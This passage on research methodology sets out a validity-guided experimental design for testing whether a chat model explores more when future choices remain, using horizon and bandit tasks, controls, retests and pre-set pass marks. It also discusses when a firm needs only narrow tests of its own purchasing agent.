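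*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns this into six stages: define the claim, validate the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The design below applies them to the claim that a particular chat model explores more when it can still use what it learns.

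The claim is about behaviour, so the measure should have a name that describes only behaviour, such as "horizon effect". This effect is the rise in the probability of choosing the less familiar machine when six choices remain instead of one, measured on the horizon task with unequal information.

To vary the wording, the experimenter writes 12 versions of the prompt by combining three cover stories, two phrasings and two history formats (raw and summarised). Every version uses the same 100 histories, each in four arrangements that differ in which letter each machine gets and which machine the prompt mentions first.

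To check reliability, the experimenter runs each prompt five times at the temperature the model's users would have, then repeats one version in full two weeks later. Lin advises such a retest even at a temperature of 0, because providers can update a model without notice.

In the second task, the model plays a bandit with three arms that each either give a reward or don't. The record shows several rounds on two of the arms and none on the third, and either one or 15 rounds remain. If the claim is right, the model should choose the untried arm more often when 15 rounds remain.

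To test whether the results carry over to a new setting, the experimenter has the model act as a purchasing agent. The model picks one of two suppliers based on their delivery scores out of 100, with one or six orders left. Before this test, the experimenter fits a regression to choices in the horizon task and fixes its coefficients. The regression must then predict the supplier choices better than two simple rules: picking the supplier with the higher average score, and picking the one used most often.

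| Part | Prompts | Answers at five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: 100 histories × 2 horizons × 4 arrangements × 12 versions | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| Retest of one version | 800 | 4,000 |
| Control: six rounds left, but new machines after each (3 versions) | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Reading check: which machine has the higher average? | 400 | 2,000 |
| Second task: 100 histories × 2 horizons × 4 arrangements × 3 versions | 2,400 | 12,000 |
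| New setting: 200 supplier records × 2 horizons | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 14,800 | 74,000 |

The control guards against a mere reaction to the word "six", and the reading check against errors in comparing averages.

All 74,000 answers come from one model, and the margin of error depends more on the number of histories than on the number of runs. If the horizon effect varies between histories with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 100 histories give a margin of error of about six points, and running the same prompts more often would hardly reduce it. The experimenter should also report the 12 versions separately, because an average effect of 15 points could mean 15 points in every version, or 60 in three versions and zero in the other nine.

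The experimenter should write down the pass marks in advance. Reasonable pass marks would be an average horizon effect of at least ten points, a positive effect in at least ten of the 12 versions, little or no effect in the control, a positive effect in the second task and success against both simple rules. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but setting them early prevents the experimenter from reporting only the prompts that worked. If the model passes everything except the raw-history versions, the experimenter can claim only that it explores more when given a summary.

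Claiming that this model explores more than others would require testing many more models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two tasks has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Comparing models with people would also require a human sample, ideally with matched materials. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes matching easier by generating the human and model versions of an experiment from one specification, but its 258 experiments mostly cover commonsense reasoning.

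### When a narrow result is enough

A firm with one model, one prompt template and one kind of decision might reasonably reply that it only needs to know what the model does in that setting. Lin accepts claims limited to an exact wording, and Freedman and Toni's regressions show that choices can be predictable within one theme. Even a surface pattern can be useful to know about. If the purchasing agent favours whichever supplier is listed first, the firm can shuffle the list.

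But even with a fixed template, supplier names, prices and the length of the record change with every order, and such features can shift choices, as the chemical names did in the biochemical study. The agent's choices also affect its later prompts, so a test on isolated records can miss a pattern that builds up over 50 orders. A model update can also invalidate the result.

The firm should therefore test the agent on a few hundred of its own past records, run it through complete sequences of orders in a simulation, and repeat both tests after each update. This is cheaper than the full design and more relevant to the firm's decision. A published bandit score then adds little, because it comes from a different prompt and often an older model. The firm can use such a score to decide what to look for, such as early commitment to the first adequate supplier, but it still has to check whether its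 own agent does this.
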